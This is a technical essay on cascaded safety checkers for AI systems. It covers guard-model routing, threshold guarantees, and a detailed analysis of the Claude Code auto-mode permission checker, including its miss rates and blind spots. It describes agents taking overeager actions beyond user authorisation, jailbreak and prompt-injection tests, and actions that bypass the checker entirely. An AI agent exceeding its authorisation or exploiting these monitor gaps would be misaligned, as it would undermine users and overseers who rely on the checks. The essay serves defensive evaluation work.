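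The last row gives the most reason to doubt the encoder's confidence. After the service has escalated every case below 99% confidence, sending the rest to YuFeng-XGuard as well still adds 4.7 points on requests and 9.0 on answers. The encoder was at least 99% confident about all of these, yet it made many mistakes that the larger model avoids. PolyGuard tests the encoder where it is weakest, so the encoder's confidence may be a better guide on English requests.

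The cascade reduces computation more than it reduces waiting time. On one graphics card handling one request at a time, the encoder took 20 milliseconds and YuFeng-XGuard took 51. If 43% of requests are escalated, the average wait is 20 + 0.43 × 51 = 42 milliseconds. If 62% are escalated, the average wait is about 52 milliseconds, slightly longer than if every request went straight to YuFeng-XGuard, although the cascade still does about a third less computation.

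*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a cascade inside a single 4-billion-parameter cybersecurity model. The model scores every request in one pass, then generates a short verdict only if the score is between 0.3 and 0.7. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public set in which the harmless requests are worded to resemble attacks.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share with a generated verdict |
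|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Score alone, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Cascade, scores of 0.3 to 0.7 escalated | 94.4% | 14.8% | 34% |
| Generated verdict for every request | 96.6% | 14.3% | 100% |

The cascade caught more attacks than the score alone at a threshold of 0.3, but it more than doubled the false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 had almost the same effect without generating anything. The cascade and the lower threshold differed by about three false alarms on the 210 harmless requests.

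The cascade did poorly partly because it flagged every score above 0.2 that fell outside the band, so it blocked a request scoring 0.25 outright but escalated one scoring 0.5. It probably also did poorly because both verdicts come from the same model and share many of its mistakes. Across his other tests, Mayoral-Vilches found that combining the two modes beat using either one alone where they made different mistakes. Anthropic found much the same with its probe and its text-reading classifier.

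The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Mayoral-Vilches tested the model on 116 constructed tool calls of the kind a coding agent makes, 37 of which were safe only with input from a trusted source. The model got 80.6% of all labels right. But at a threshold of 0.5 it caught 24% of those 37 calls, with no false alarms, and at 0.2 it caught 76%, with half of its flags wrong. The cascade escalated two thirds of the calls and caught 60% of the 37, so a provider that tuned it for overall accuracy would have missed 40% of the calls that mattered most.

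### Training a router on past corrections

A learned router tries to find the mistakes that confidence hides. Lee and colleagues trained theirs for a pair of guard models, the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. They ran both on the training portion of WildGuardMix, for which the correct labels are known, and gave each case a new label:

t = 1 if the large guard is right and the small guard is wrong; otherwise t = 0.

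The *Hitman* exchange gets a 1. A case gets a 0 if both guards get it right or both get it wrong, because escalating it would change nothing.

Few cases had the label 1, so the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example and labelled these the same way. They also balanced the two labels within each training batch. Without the paraphrases, the router did worse on new data.

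The router is a three-layer neural network. It takes as input the numbers that the small guard's last layer produces at the last token of the text, which the small guard also uses to reach its verdict. Since the small guard has already computed these numbers, the router adds little computation. If the router's output exceeds a threshold, the system runs the large guard and uses its verdict. Otherwise, it keeps the small guard's verdict.

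How well the router worked depended heavily on its input. When the researchers gave it features from ModernBERT, a separate text encoder, it fitted its training cases but did badly on new ones. Features from the small guard's earlier layers also worked less well than those from its last layer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the last layer holds information about which cases the small guard can and can't judge reliably. The router can use more of this information than the guard's single output probability conveys.

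An oracle that uses the large guard only when t = 1 shows how well a perfect router could perform.

| Checker | F1 on the WildGuardMix test set | Cases decided by the large guard |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 0.67 | 0% |
| Large guard alone | 0.71 | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.81 | 5.09% |

The oracle beats the large guard because it keeps the small guard's verdict wherever the small guard is right and the large one is wrong. Using the large guard everywhere raises F1 only a quarter as much as the oracle does, since it corrects the small guard's mistakes on that 5.09% of cases but makes new ones elsewhere. This is an argument for selective escalation even if computing were free. But no service can build the oracle, because it has to run both guards and look up the correct answer. The 5.09% also comes from a test set with many difficult items, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of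 hard cases in ordinary traffic.

Lee and colleagues scored the real router by how well it predicted t. Its F1 for this task, averaged over six test sets, was 0.50. A router gets that score if, for example, it finds half of the hard cases and half of its escalations are useful. The main alternative escalated by entropy, a measure of the small guard's uncertainty,

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

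which is 1 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Escalating above an entropy of 0.5 amounts to a confidence band from 0.11 to 0.89, and this rule scored 0.35. The router also did better when the researchers replaced the large guard with the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, by 0.53 to 0.36. It lost to entropy with both large guards on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set.

The comparison may overstate the router's advantage. After temperature scaling, the entropy rule's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of cases, so the entire drop must come from keeping the cut-off at 0.5 while the entropy values changed. If the choice of cut-off can halve the score, a better one might raise it above 0.35 and reduce the router's lead.

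In the full system with the two Llama guards, the router came close to the large guard's F1 with less delay than either the large guard or the entropy rules. Like the oracle, it escalated most often on attacks that rely on persuasion. It escalated less often on a well-known type of attack that the small guard had probably seen in training.

The researchers also prove a bound on the router's performance. Let R be the average cross-entropy loss of the combined system. Then

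R_router ≤ R_oracle + M·√P(wrong choice),

where P(wrong choice) is the share of cases on which the router and the oracle choose different guards, and M is the root-mean-square difference between the two guards' losses. As the router improves, P(wrong choice) falls and the two systems converge.

The bound is too loose to show that a particular router is any good. A router that never escalates makes the wrong choice on 5.09% of the WildGuardMix cases, namely all the hard ones. A router that finds half of the hard cases and needlessly escalates the same number of other cases is also wrong on 5.09%. The bound adds 0.23M to the oracle's loss for both, although the second router corrects half of the correctable mistakes.

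Because of the square root, the bound also usually overstates the added loss. If the two guards' losses differed by the same amount M on every case, wrong choices on 5.09% of cases could add at most 0.05M to the average loss, less than a quarter of the bound. The bound is exact only if the guards' losses differ on the misrouted cases and no others, which is unlikely.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their router. First, it gets no direct information about the large guard, so it has to infer from the small guard's state which cases the large one would get right. Adding the large guard's features made the router more accurate, but it also made the system slower than the large guard alone. Second, the router depends on training data that cover the boundary between easy and hard cases, so it helps with the nerve-agent request only if those data included similar gaps in the small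 guard's knowledge.

### Routing by type of threat

A router can also sort cases by type of danger instead of difficulty. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that a single guard model has to learn conflicting rules. For example, an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a safety rule, but nothing in the text resembles hate speech or a cyberattack. Their system, RouteGuard, therefore has five small experts of 0.6 billion parameters each, covering agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads each conversation and lists the experts that should examine it, or returns an empty list if the conversation looks harmless.

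The researchers trained and tested the system on 32,460 conversations from nine public data sets, with new labels for 15 categories of harm. Three commercial language models labelled every conversation. They agreed on both safety and harm categories for 20,133 conversations, and human annotators decided the remaining 12,327. Three capable models therefore disagreed on 38% of the collection, which gives an idea of how many test cases are hard by any definition.

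The table compares RouteGuard with single guard models that the researchers trained on the same data. The last two columns cover data sets that they did not use for training.

| Checker | F1 on unsafe cases, familiar sources | F1 on categories, familiar sources | F1 on unsafe cases, new sources | F1 on categories, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.3 | 71.8 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
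| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 90.5 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| RouteGuard, 4-billion router | 91.5 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| RouteGuard, 8-billion router | 91.5 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 53.0 |

RouteGuard hardly improves the decision between safe and unsafe, but it is clearly better at naming the category of harm in data from new sources. This helps a service that treats categories differently.

RouteGuard also reverses the usual order of a cascade. Its router uses the most compute and reads every case, while the experts use less and read only some. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scored an F1 of 88.7 on unsafe cases, below the 89.8 of a single trained guard of that size. RouteGuard clears a conversation without further checks if the router returns an empty list, so the router has to be a good safety checker itself.

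The experts are better evidence that specialisation can take little compute. On agent safety, the 0.6-billion-parameter expert had an F1 of 94.4 across its categories, compared with 83.1 for a general guard of 8 billion parameters. It also did slightly better on cybersecurity and physical harm, while the larger guard did better on social risks and non-violent misconduct. Developers can add an expert for a new threat without retraining the others, but they have to update the router, for which Mo and colleagues used 20% of the data from all areas. They acknowledge that dividing up the threats differently might work better, and that their tests on new sources didn't cover new languages or newly emerging threats.

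### Setting a threshold to meet a target

When choosing a threshold, a provider may want a guarantee such as "the small checker's verdicts are right at least 90% of the time". Picking the threshold that reaches 90% on a labelled sample doesn't guarantee this, because the checker's accuracy on that sample may, by chance, be higher than its accuracy on new cases.

Jung and colleagues solve this with a standard statistical test. They take a sample of cases with human labels and start with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9% confidence. They count the model's errors on the cases above the threshold and compute an upper limit for its true error rate. If the limit is within the permitted error α, they lower the threshold slightly and test again. Otherwise, they stop and use the last threshold that passed. The error rate then stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk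 of failure that the user accepts.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If the model made 5 mistakes on the 100 cases above a threshold, the upper limit on its error rate is about 9% and the threshold passes. With 6 mistakes, the limit is just over 10% and the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is only 6%. The guarantee requires this gap between the observed rate and the upper limit, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

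They applied the method to a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo that judged which of two summaries people would prefer. The target was 90% agreement with people. They ran the test 1,000 times, each with a different random sample of 500 labelled cases. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, as the method guarantees, and the two cheaper models made more than half of the judgments. When the researchers trusted GPT-4-turbo whenever its stated confidence was at least 90%, it met the target in only 42% of runs. When they skipped the statistical test and chose a threshold that reached 90% agreement on the sample, the target was met in 47.5% of runs.

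To keep its guarantee, the cascade gave no verdict on the 44% of cases where no model was confident enough. An evaluator of summaries can leave those cases out, but a chatbot has to answer or refuse, so its provider would need a default or a human reviewer.

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) uses the large model instead of people to label the sample. Its method, BARGAIN, is for processing large collections of documents. The user sets a target for accuracy, precision or recall, measured against the large model's verdicts. A provider could use it to certify that the large checker would also have cleared at least 99% of the cases the small one clears.

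The number of labels this takes depends on the test. A simple method based on Hoeffding's inequality accepts a threshold if the observed share of agreement is at least

T + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)),

where T is the target, n is the number of labelled cases above the threshold, and α is now the permitted chance of wrongly accepting it. For a target of 99% and α = 10%, this takes more than 11,500 labels even if the two checkers never disagree. An exact binomial test would need only 230 in that situation, because a long run without any disagreement is very unlikely if the true rate of disagreement is above 1%. BARGAIN exploits the same fact by taking the observed variation into account, which is small when nearly all labels agree. It also collects labels where they are most informative, starting at strict thresholds and stopping when one fails.

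On eight real data sets, BARGAIN reduced use of the large model by up to 86% more than SUPG, an earlier method whose guarantee holds only for very large samples. In some cases, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time when the permitted failure rate was 10%.

A small checker can meet a target for agreement with a large one and still be unsafe. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a small checker that clears everything agrees with a perfect large one 99.99% of the time. Recall, the share of dangerous requests caught, would be a better target, but Zeighami and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recall and remain useful when a collection contains few positive cases. *Conformal Arbitrage* instead sets the threshold between a main model and a more cautious "guardian" so that the long-run frequency of violations stays below a chosen quota. With dangerous requests this rare,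 a provider would have to set the quota below one in 10,000 for it to require any checking.

All these guarantees also require the sample to represent the cases the threshold will be applied to. BARGAIN meets this condition because it draws its sample from the fixed collection it will process. That approach would suit a provider that reviews last month's stored conversations. For live traffic, Jung and colleagues have to assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

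That assumption can fail without an attack, for example when a service opens in a new country or replaces its generator. The effect could be large. In tests by Mo and colleagues, the F1 of the trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.3 to 36.9 on conversations from new sources, though part of the fall may reflect a lower share of unsafe cases there. A provider can draw a new sample every week and adjust the threshold, but the guarantee then covers only traffic like last week's, and users trying to get past the checker can change their requests within the week.

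## What delegation lets through

The first stage of a cascade will clear some dangerous cases at any threshold the provider chooses. How much this matters depends on whether the large checker would have caught them and how many other dangerous cases the large checker clears.

### How the errors of two stages combine

Suppose a cascade blocks a case only if both stages flag it. Let r1 be the share of all dangerous cases that the first stage escalates, and r2 the share of those escalated cases that the second stage blocks. The recall of the cascade is then

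R = r1·r2,

and its miss rate is

1 − R = (1 − r1) + r1·(1 − r2).

The first term counts the dangerous cases that the first stage clears, which the second stage has no chance to catch. The second term counts the dangerous cases that the second stage receives and releases. If the first stage escalates a share f1 of harmless cases and the second stage blocks a share f2 of those, the cascade's false-alarm rate is f1·f2. Adding a second stage therefore removes false alarms but adds misses.

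In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests are dangerous. A first stage with r1 = 99% and f1 = 10% escalates 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A second stage with r2 = 95% and f2 = 1% then blocks about 94 of the dangerous requests and 1,000 of the harmless ones. Six dangerous requests get through. A better second stage could have stopped five of them, but the first stage never escalated the other one.

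The large checker might have missed that sixth request even without delegation. Suppose it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous requests if it read everything. The cascade also catches 95 if the request that the first stage cleared is one of the five the large checker would have missed, and 94 otherwise. With the second stage's threshold unchanged, the only additional misses from delegation are dangerous requests that the first stage clears and the large checker would have blocked. Their share of all dangerous requests can't exceed 1 − r1.

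The provider can make up for some of this by changing the second stage's threshold. Harmless cases that the first stage clears can no longer become false alarms, so the second stage can flag more readily without raising the total number of refusals. This may be how Anthropic's cascades did no worse than its single exchange classifier, though that comparison rests on the few vulnerabilities its red-teamers found.

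### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a checker decides instead.

Many actions never reach the checker. An allowlist lets through actions that only read or search, along with those the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is so broad that it would let the agent run any code. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the checker, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

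The checker first outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks, the same model reads the same input again with instructions to reason carefully in writing, and its second verdict determines whether the action runs.

Auto mode thus delegates to a quicker pass of the same model, not to a smaller model. The second pass can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first, so escalation adds little computation beyond the written reasoning. The quick pass also has the same general knowledge as the slow one, so the results don't show what would happen with a small first-stage model that had no knowledge of an obscure poison.

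Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
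|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Share of flagged actions that the second pass releases | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The quick pass flags 93.4% of overeager actions and the full system blocks 83%, so the second pass releases about 11% (1 − 83/93.4) of the overeager actions it reviews. It releases 95% of the harmless ones, so its reasoning distinguishes the two fairly well.

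Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones. The quick pass alone would block 93 of them, along with about 8,500 harmless actions. Both passes together would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. The second pass would therefore prevent about 780 false alarms for each dangerous action it released.

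Without the second pass, auto mode would hardly be usable. An agent that took 200 harmless actions of the kind the checker reviews would trigger 17 false alarms on average with the first pass alone, and fewer than one with both. A single false alarm does little harm, since the agent learns the reason and usually finds another way. But after 20 blocked actions in a session, or three in a row, auto mode stops and hands the decision back to the user.

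The figures also limit how much of the 17% miss rate can be due to delegation. If Anthropic ran the reasoning pass on every action, that pass would presumably still release the dangerous actions it releases now, which are 10.4% of all dangerous actions. At best, it would catch all of the 6.6% that the quick pass clears. The miss rate would therefore be between 10.4% and 17%, and most of the misses would remain. A provider that wanted fewer misses would do better to improve the reasoning pass than to run it more often.

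In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the checker's instructions, but every fix it found made the checker worse overall.

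These figures are based on only 52 actions. The 17% is nine actions, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%, and the interval for the 11% is about 5% to 23%. A miss rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so that figure is presumably an average over several runs. The quick pass probably also looks slightly better than it is, because Anthropic tuned it on these same actions.

Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The intervals don't account for this selection bias. Unnoticed actions may also be harder for a checker to notice.

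### What the checker is not shown

The formula for two stages leaves out the dangerous actions that bypass both. If a share s of dangerous actions reaches the checker at all, the recall of the whole system is

R = s·r1·r2.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open which files or machines the agent could touch, or how much risk it could take. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project and so never reached the checker. The system as a whole missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Of the actions it saw, the checker missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

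If the system let through every dangerous action that bypassed the checker, these rates imply that s was 0.190/0.297, or 64%. Out of 100 dangerous actions, about 36 bypassed the checker, and it allowed 45 of the rest and blocked 19. A better checker could have blocked more of the 45, but the 36 would have reached it only if the allowlist had been shorter.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81.0% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were different. They chose tasks with the kind of ambiguity about consent that the checker handles badly. The 81.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but it shows how much a miss rate can depend on the choice of test cases.

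The checker also has incomplete information about the actions it reviews. Auto mode gives it the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools returned. Otherwise the agent could persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and a hostile web page could give the checker instructions. Anthropic found that the checker did worse on the overeager actions when it received this material. Given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the tool results, the checker often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a particular job on a shared computer, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

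Sometimes even the complete conversation doesn't show whether a command is safe. Programmers often use the command "make clean" to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool with a hidden harmful effect. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

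The researchers ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker, so their results don't measure Anthropic's own version. With Luna, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no checker. They then replaced auto mode's checker with Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the same model a short report of what changed. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%.

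When the checker read the full dialogue instead of the command alone, harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the share of safe twins it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. It blocked more commands without getting better at distinguishing harmful ones from their safe twins. With the report of effects, harm fell to 7.8% and only 1.0% of the safe twins were blocked.

Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around hidden effects, so the benefit in everyday work is probably smaller. On SABER, a broader set of 682 coding tasks by other researchers, replacing auto mode's checker with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both results matter for cascades because, when both stages read the same text, even a larger or more careful second stage can't detect a danger that the text doesn't show.

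### Auto mode and human approvers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since become the built-in starting mode for most interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on human approvers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

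The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
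| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the testers had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose real code. Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and published the result. It doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in the study, or how many different commands the vendor used. If a few commands recurred hundreds of times, auto mode's 89% would depend heavily on which ones they were.

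The experiment compares auto mode with people who click through requests out of habit, as many users apparently do. Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use. The experiment tested the quick pass and the reasoning pass only together, so it can't show whether the quick pass should clear actions on its own.

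Anthropic adds evidence from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work. Anthropic also doesn't explain what made its systems flag a session. If a blocked action was enough to flag one, many of auto mode's flagged sessions would involve no harm, which alone would lower its percentage.

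### Why average accuracy hides misses

A provider that compares a cascade with a large checker by average accuracy will hardly notice the additional dangerous cases the cascade misses. Kuamr and colleagues score checkers by weighted F1, which averages the F1 for harmless cases and the F1 for dangerous ones, weighting each by how common those cases are. Suppose a checker sees 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, and catches 43 of the dangerous ones without a single false alarm. Its F1 is 0.997 for harmless cases and 0.60 for dangerous ones. The weighted average is 0.993, although the checker missed 57 of the 100 dangerous cases. A recall this low is realistic. Kuamr and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which language models moderating online content rarely flagged harmless posts but caught as few as 43.1% of the violations.

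Users who adapt to refusals also drift towards the first stage's blind spots, which an average over past cases doesn't show.

### Misses are too rare to find by sampling

A provider can measure recall directly by collecting dangerous cases and counting how many get through. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that a checker catches all of n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a perfect result on the test must be at most 5% likely at m = 0.01. That requires

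n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 299,

so about 300 dangerous cases without a single miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 470. To show a rate below 0.1%, the provider needs about 3,000 cases and no misses. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a miss show that the rate is below 3/n.

Published tests are often much smaller. Even if auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions, Anthropic could have concluded only that its miss rate was below about 5.6%. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models that review code, repeated its runs 20 times to see how often a verdict changed, and could show only that verdicts changed less than about 16% of the time.

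Even a large test can be inconclusive when the event it measures is rare. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test whether hostile instructions hidden in outside content could take over Anthropic's agents. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which is two in 2,160 if each model faced 720 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no successes. The result is therefore consistent with auto mode protecting well, but also with it adding nothing to the protection the models provide themselves.

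Collecting 300 dangerous cases is feasible, but they show only how the checker handles cases that somebody thought to collect. Finding the dangerous cases that nobody thought of is much harder, because a provider has to audit the traffic that the checker cleared. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the checker catches 99% of the dangerous ones, about one cleared request in a million is dangerous. An auditor who read three million cleared requests would expect to find three dangerous ones, but would still have a 5% chance of finding none. At 30 seconds per request, the reading would take one person 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work.

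The large checker can do most of this reading. But if it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, it will flag about 1,500 of the three million, and people will have to find the three dangerous ones among them. The audit will also miss any dangerous request that the large checker can't recognise, so it counts the requests that get through because of delegation but not those that both checkers would miss.

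### Random escalation and delayed review

Supporters of cascades reply that large providers have enough traffic for such audits. Suppose the service sends a random share a of cleared cases to the large checker. With the notation of the earlier cost formula, the average cost per case becomes

C = c1 + [e + (1 − e)·a]·c2.

At an escalation rate of 5.5%, auditing 1% of cleared requests (a = 1%) raises the second stage's cost by about 17%, from 0.055c2 to 0.064c2. A service with 300 million cleared requests a month would audit three million of them each month, while a service with three million requests a month would need more than eight years to audit that many.

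Random escalation hardly improves the cascade's recall, because it catches at most 1% of the first stage's misses. It is useful because it shows the provider what kinds of cases the first stage misses, so the developers can add similar examples to its training data. It is also more useful against persistent users than against a single request. If a user sends 100 dangerous requests that the first stage would clear, there is a 63% chance that at least one is randomly escalated, and the provider can then review the whole account.

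The provider can find more misses for the same money by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. Suppose half of the first stage's misses are among the 5% of cleared cases with the highest scores. If the provider audits 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, it still examines about 1% of cleared traffic, but finds just over 5% of the misses instead of the 1% it would find by sampling uniformly. It still has to audit low-scoring cases, because that is where it would find a case like the nerve-agent request.

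Uneven sampling makes the estimate of recall less certain, as *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) illustrates. The study used a classifier to judge which of the security rules developers write for Claude Code could be enforced through its built-in controls instead. To check the classifier, annotators labelled 60 items from each of three groups of its verdicts, and the researchers weighted each group by its size. Each labelled item from the largest group stood for about 63 items. The classifier's estimated precision was 89%, with an interval of 82% to 96%, but its estimated recall was 67%, with an interval of 52% to 87%. Precision depends only on the items a classifier flags, which are few and easy to sample, while recall also depends on what it missed among the many others, where finding a single miss can change the estimate considerably. In an audit that samples 0.5% of low-scoring requests,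 each miss found would stand for 200.

The large checker could later review every cleared case instead of a sample. This saves no computation, though it could save money if the provider can run the reviews more cheaply at quiet times. A late verdict may be acceptable for a chatbot if the danger comes from a long project for which the user needs many answers, but an agent can do the harm in one action, before the review takes place.

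Wu and colleagues tested something close to delayed review with YoloFS, a system that shows the agent which files each command has changed and leaves it to undo any damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. On SABER, harm was about as common with YoloFS as with no checker at all, partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it out. An independent large checker would probably notice more than the agent that made the mistake, but it couldn't take back the password either.

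### Stages that make different mistakes

A provider can also choose checkers whose mistakes are less alike, but this helps only if it combines their verdicts with the right rule. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of dangerous cases. If the service blocks only when both flag a case, it catches 90% when they miss exactly the same cases, but 81% when their misses are independent. If either checker can block a case alone, independent misses raise recall to 99%, but the service also blocks every safe case that either checker flags by mistake.

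Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of letting any one checker block a request. Despite the title, the checkers they combined at each stage don't form a cascade in the sense used here, because each one reads every request. They counted an attack on a forbidden goal as successful if any of a fixed number of attempts got through, and averaged the results over five attacks and two older generators.

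| Checkers that read the request | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, 86 million parameters | 54.0% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 79.9% |
| Both | 86.7% |
| Both, and a 20-billion-parameter model | 94.2% |

WildGuard alone let through 20.1% of the successful attacks, and adding a checker about 80 times smaller reduced this to 13.3%. If the two had made independent mistakes, about 9% would have got through, so the attacks they miss overlap but are far from identical. Adding the small checker did not lower the quality of the generators' answers to normal requests. On two newer generators, the pair refused only 1.2% of 250 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. In a cascade, this rule suits the first stage best, and OpenAI already uses it there with its text and activation classifiers.

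Two very different checkers can still miss the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those that auto mode allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% that auto mode blocked alone.

A checker that sees different evidence may add more. More text had not helped Wu and colleagues' checker, but Caper's report of a command's effects did. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic also gave the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those it had previously missed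 and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Such a check can't simply be placed behind a first stage that reads text, because that stage would clear a harmful "make clean" as readily as a harmless one. Wu and colleagues therefore run it on every shell command, which typically takes about 3.2 seconds for the verdict and another half second for the isolated run. An agent that issued 200 commands would wait roughly 12 minutes. A provider could reserve the check for commands that run code from the project, since a first stage can recognise those far more easily than it can tell which of them are dangerous.

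## How capable the checker must be relative to the generator

How capable a checker must be relative to the generator depends mostly on whether the task has a quick check. Tasks that have one support the view that checking is easier than producing, so the checker can be much weaker than the generator. Other tasks support the opposing view that a checker can't judge output it can't understand, so each more capable generator needs a more capable checker.

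### Tasks with and without a quick check

Writing a fast function to sort a list of numbers takes skill, but a unit test only has to run the function on sample inputs and confirm that each output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. The test works equally well whether a student or the most capable model wrote the function, so the test doesn't have to improve as the generator does.

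Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test results, and the agent deletes a folder that the user still needed for a report. No unit test covers this. The checker has to work out which results the user considered old and what else the folder was for, just as the agent had to in order to do the job properly. If the wording of the request misled the agent, it will probably mislead a checker of similar ability, and a weaker checker may not notice that anything is in doubt. Auto mode missed many cases like this.

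A quick check can miss unsafe behavior that it doesn't test for. A sorting function that also sends the list to an outside server would still pass the unit test above, because the test only checks that the code works. A provider can sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one. There is no quick check for whether an agent exceeded what the user meant, but there is one for whether a command deleted a file the user hadn't named, and such a deletion may be enough reason to stop and ask. Caper's reports of what each command changed similarly make the checker's job easier.

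Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much checking helps on different tasks. They had language models solve problems from nine test sets and judge each other's answers, and defined the gain from a checker as

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

If a generator is right 60% of the time and 80% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge. A finished Sudoku takes far less work to check than to solve, but checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Safety judgments often depend on such knowledge. If a checker's training data didn't include an obscure name for a nerve agent, the checker can't make up for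 that by applying a simple rule, as it can when it checks a Sudoku for repeated digits.

### Stronger generators make subtler errors

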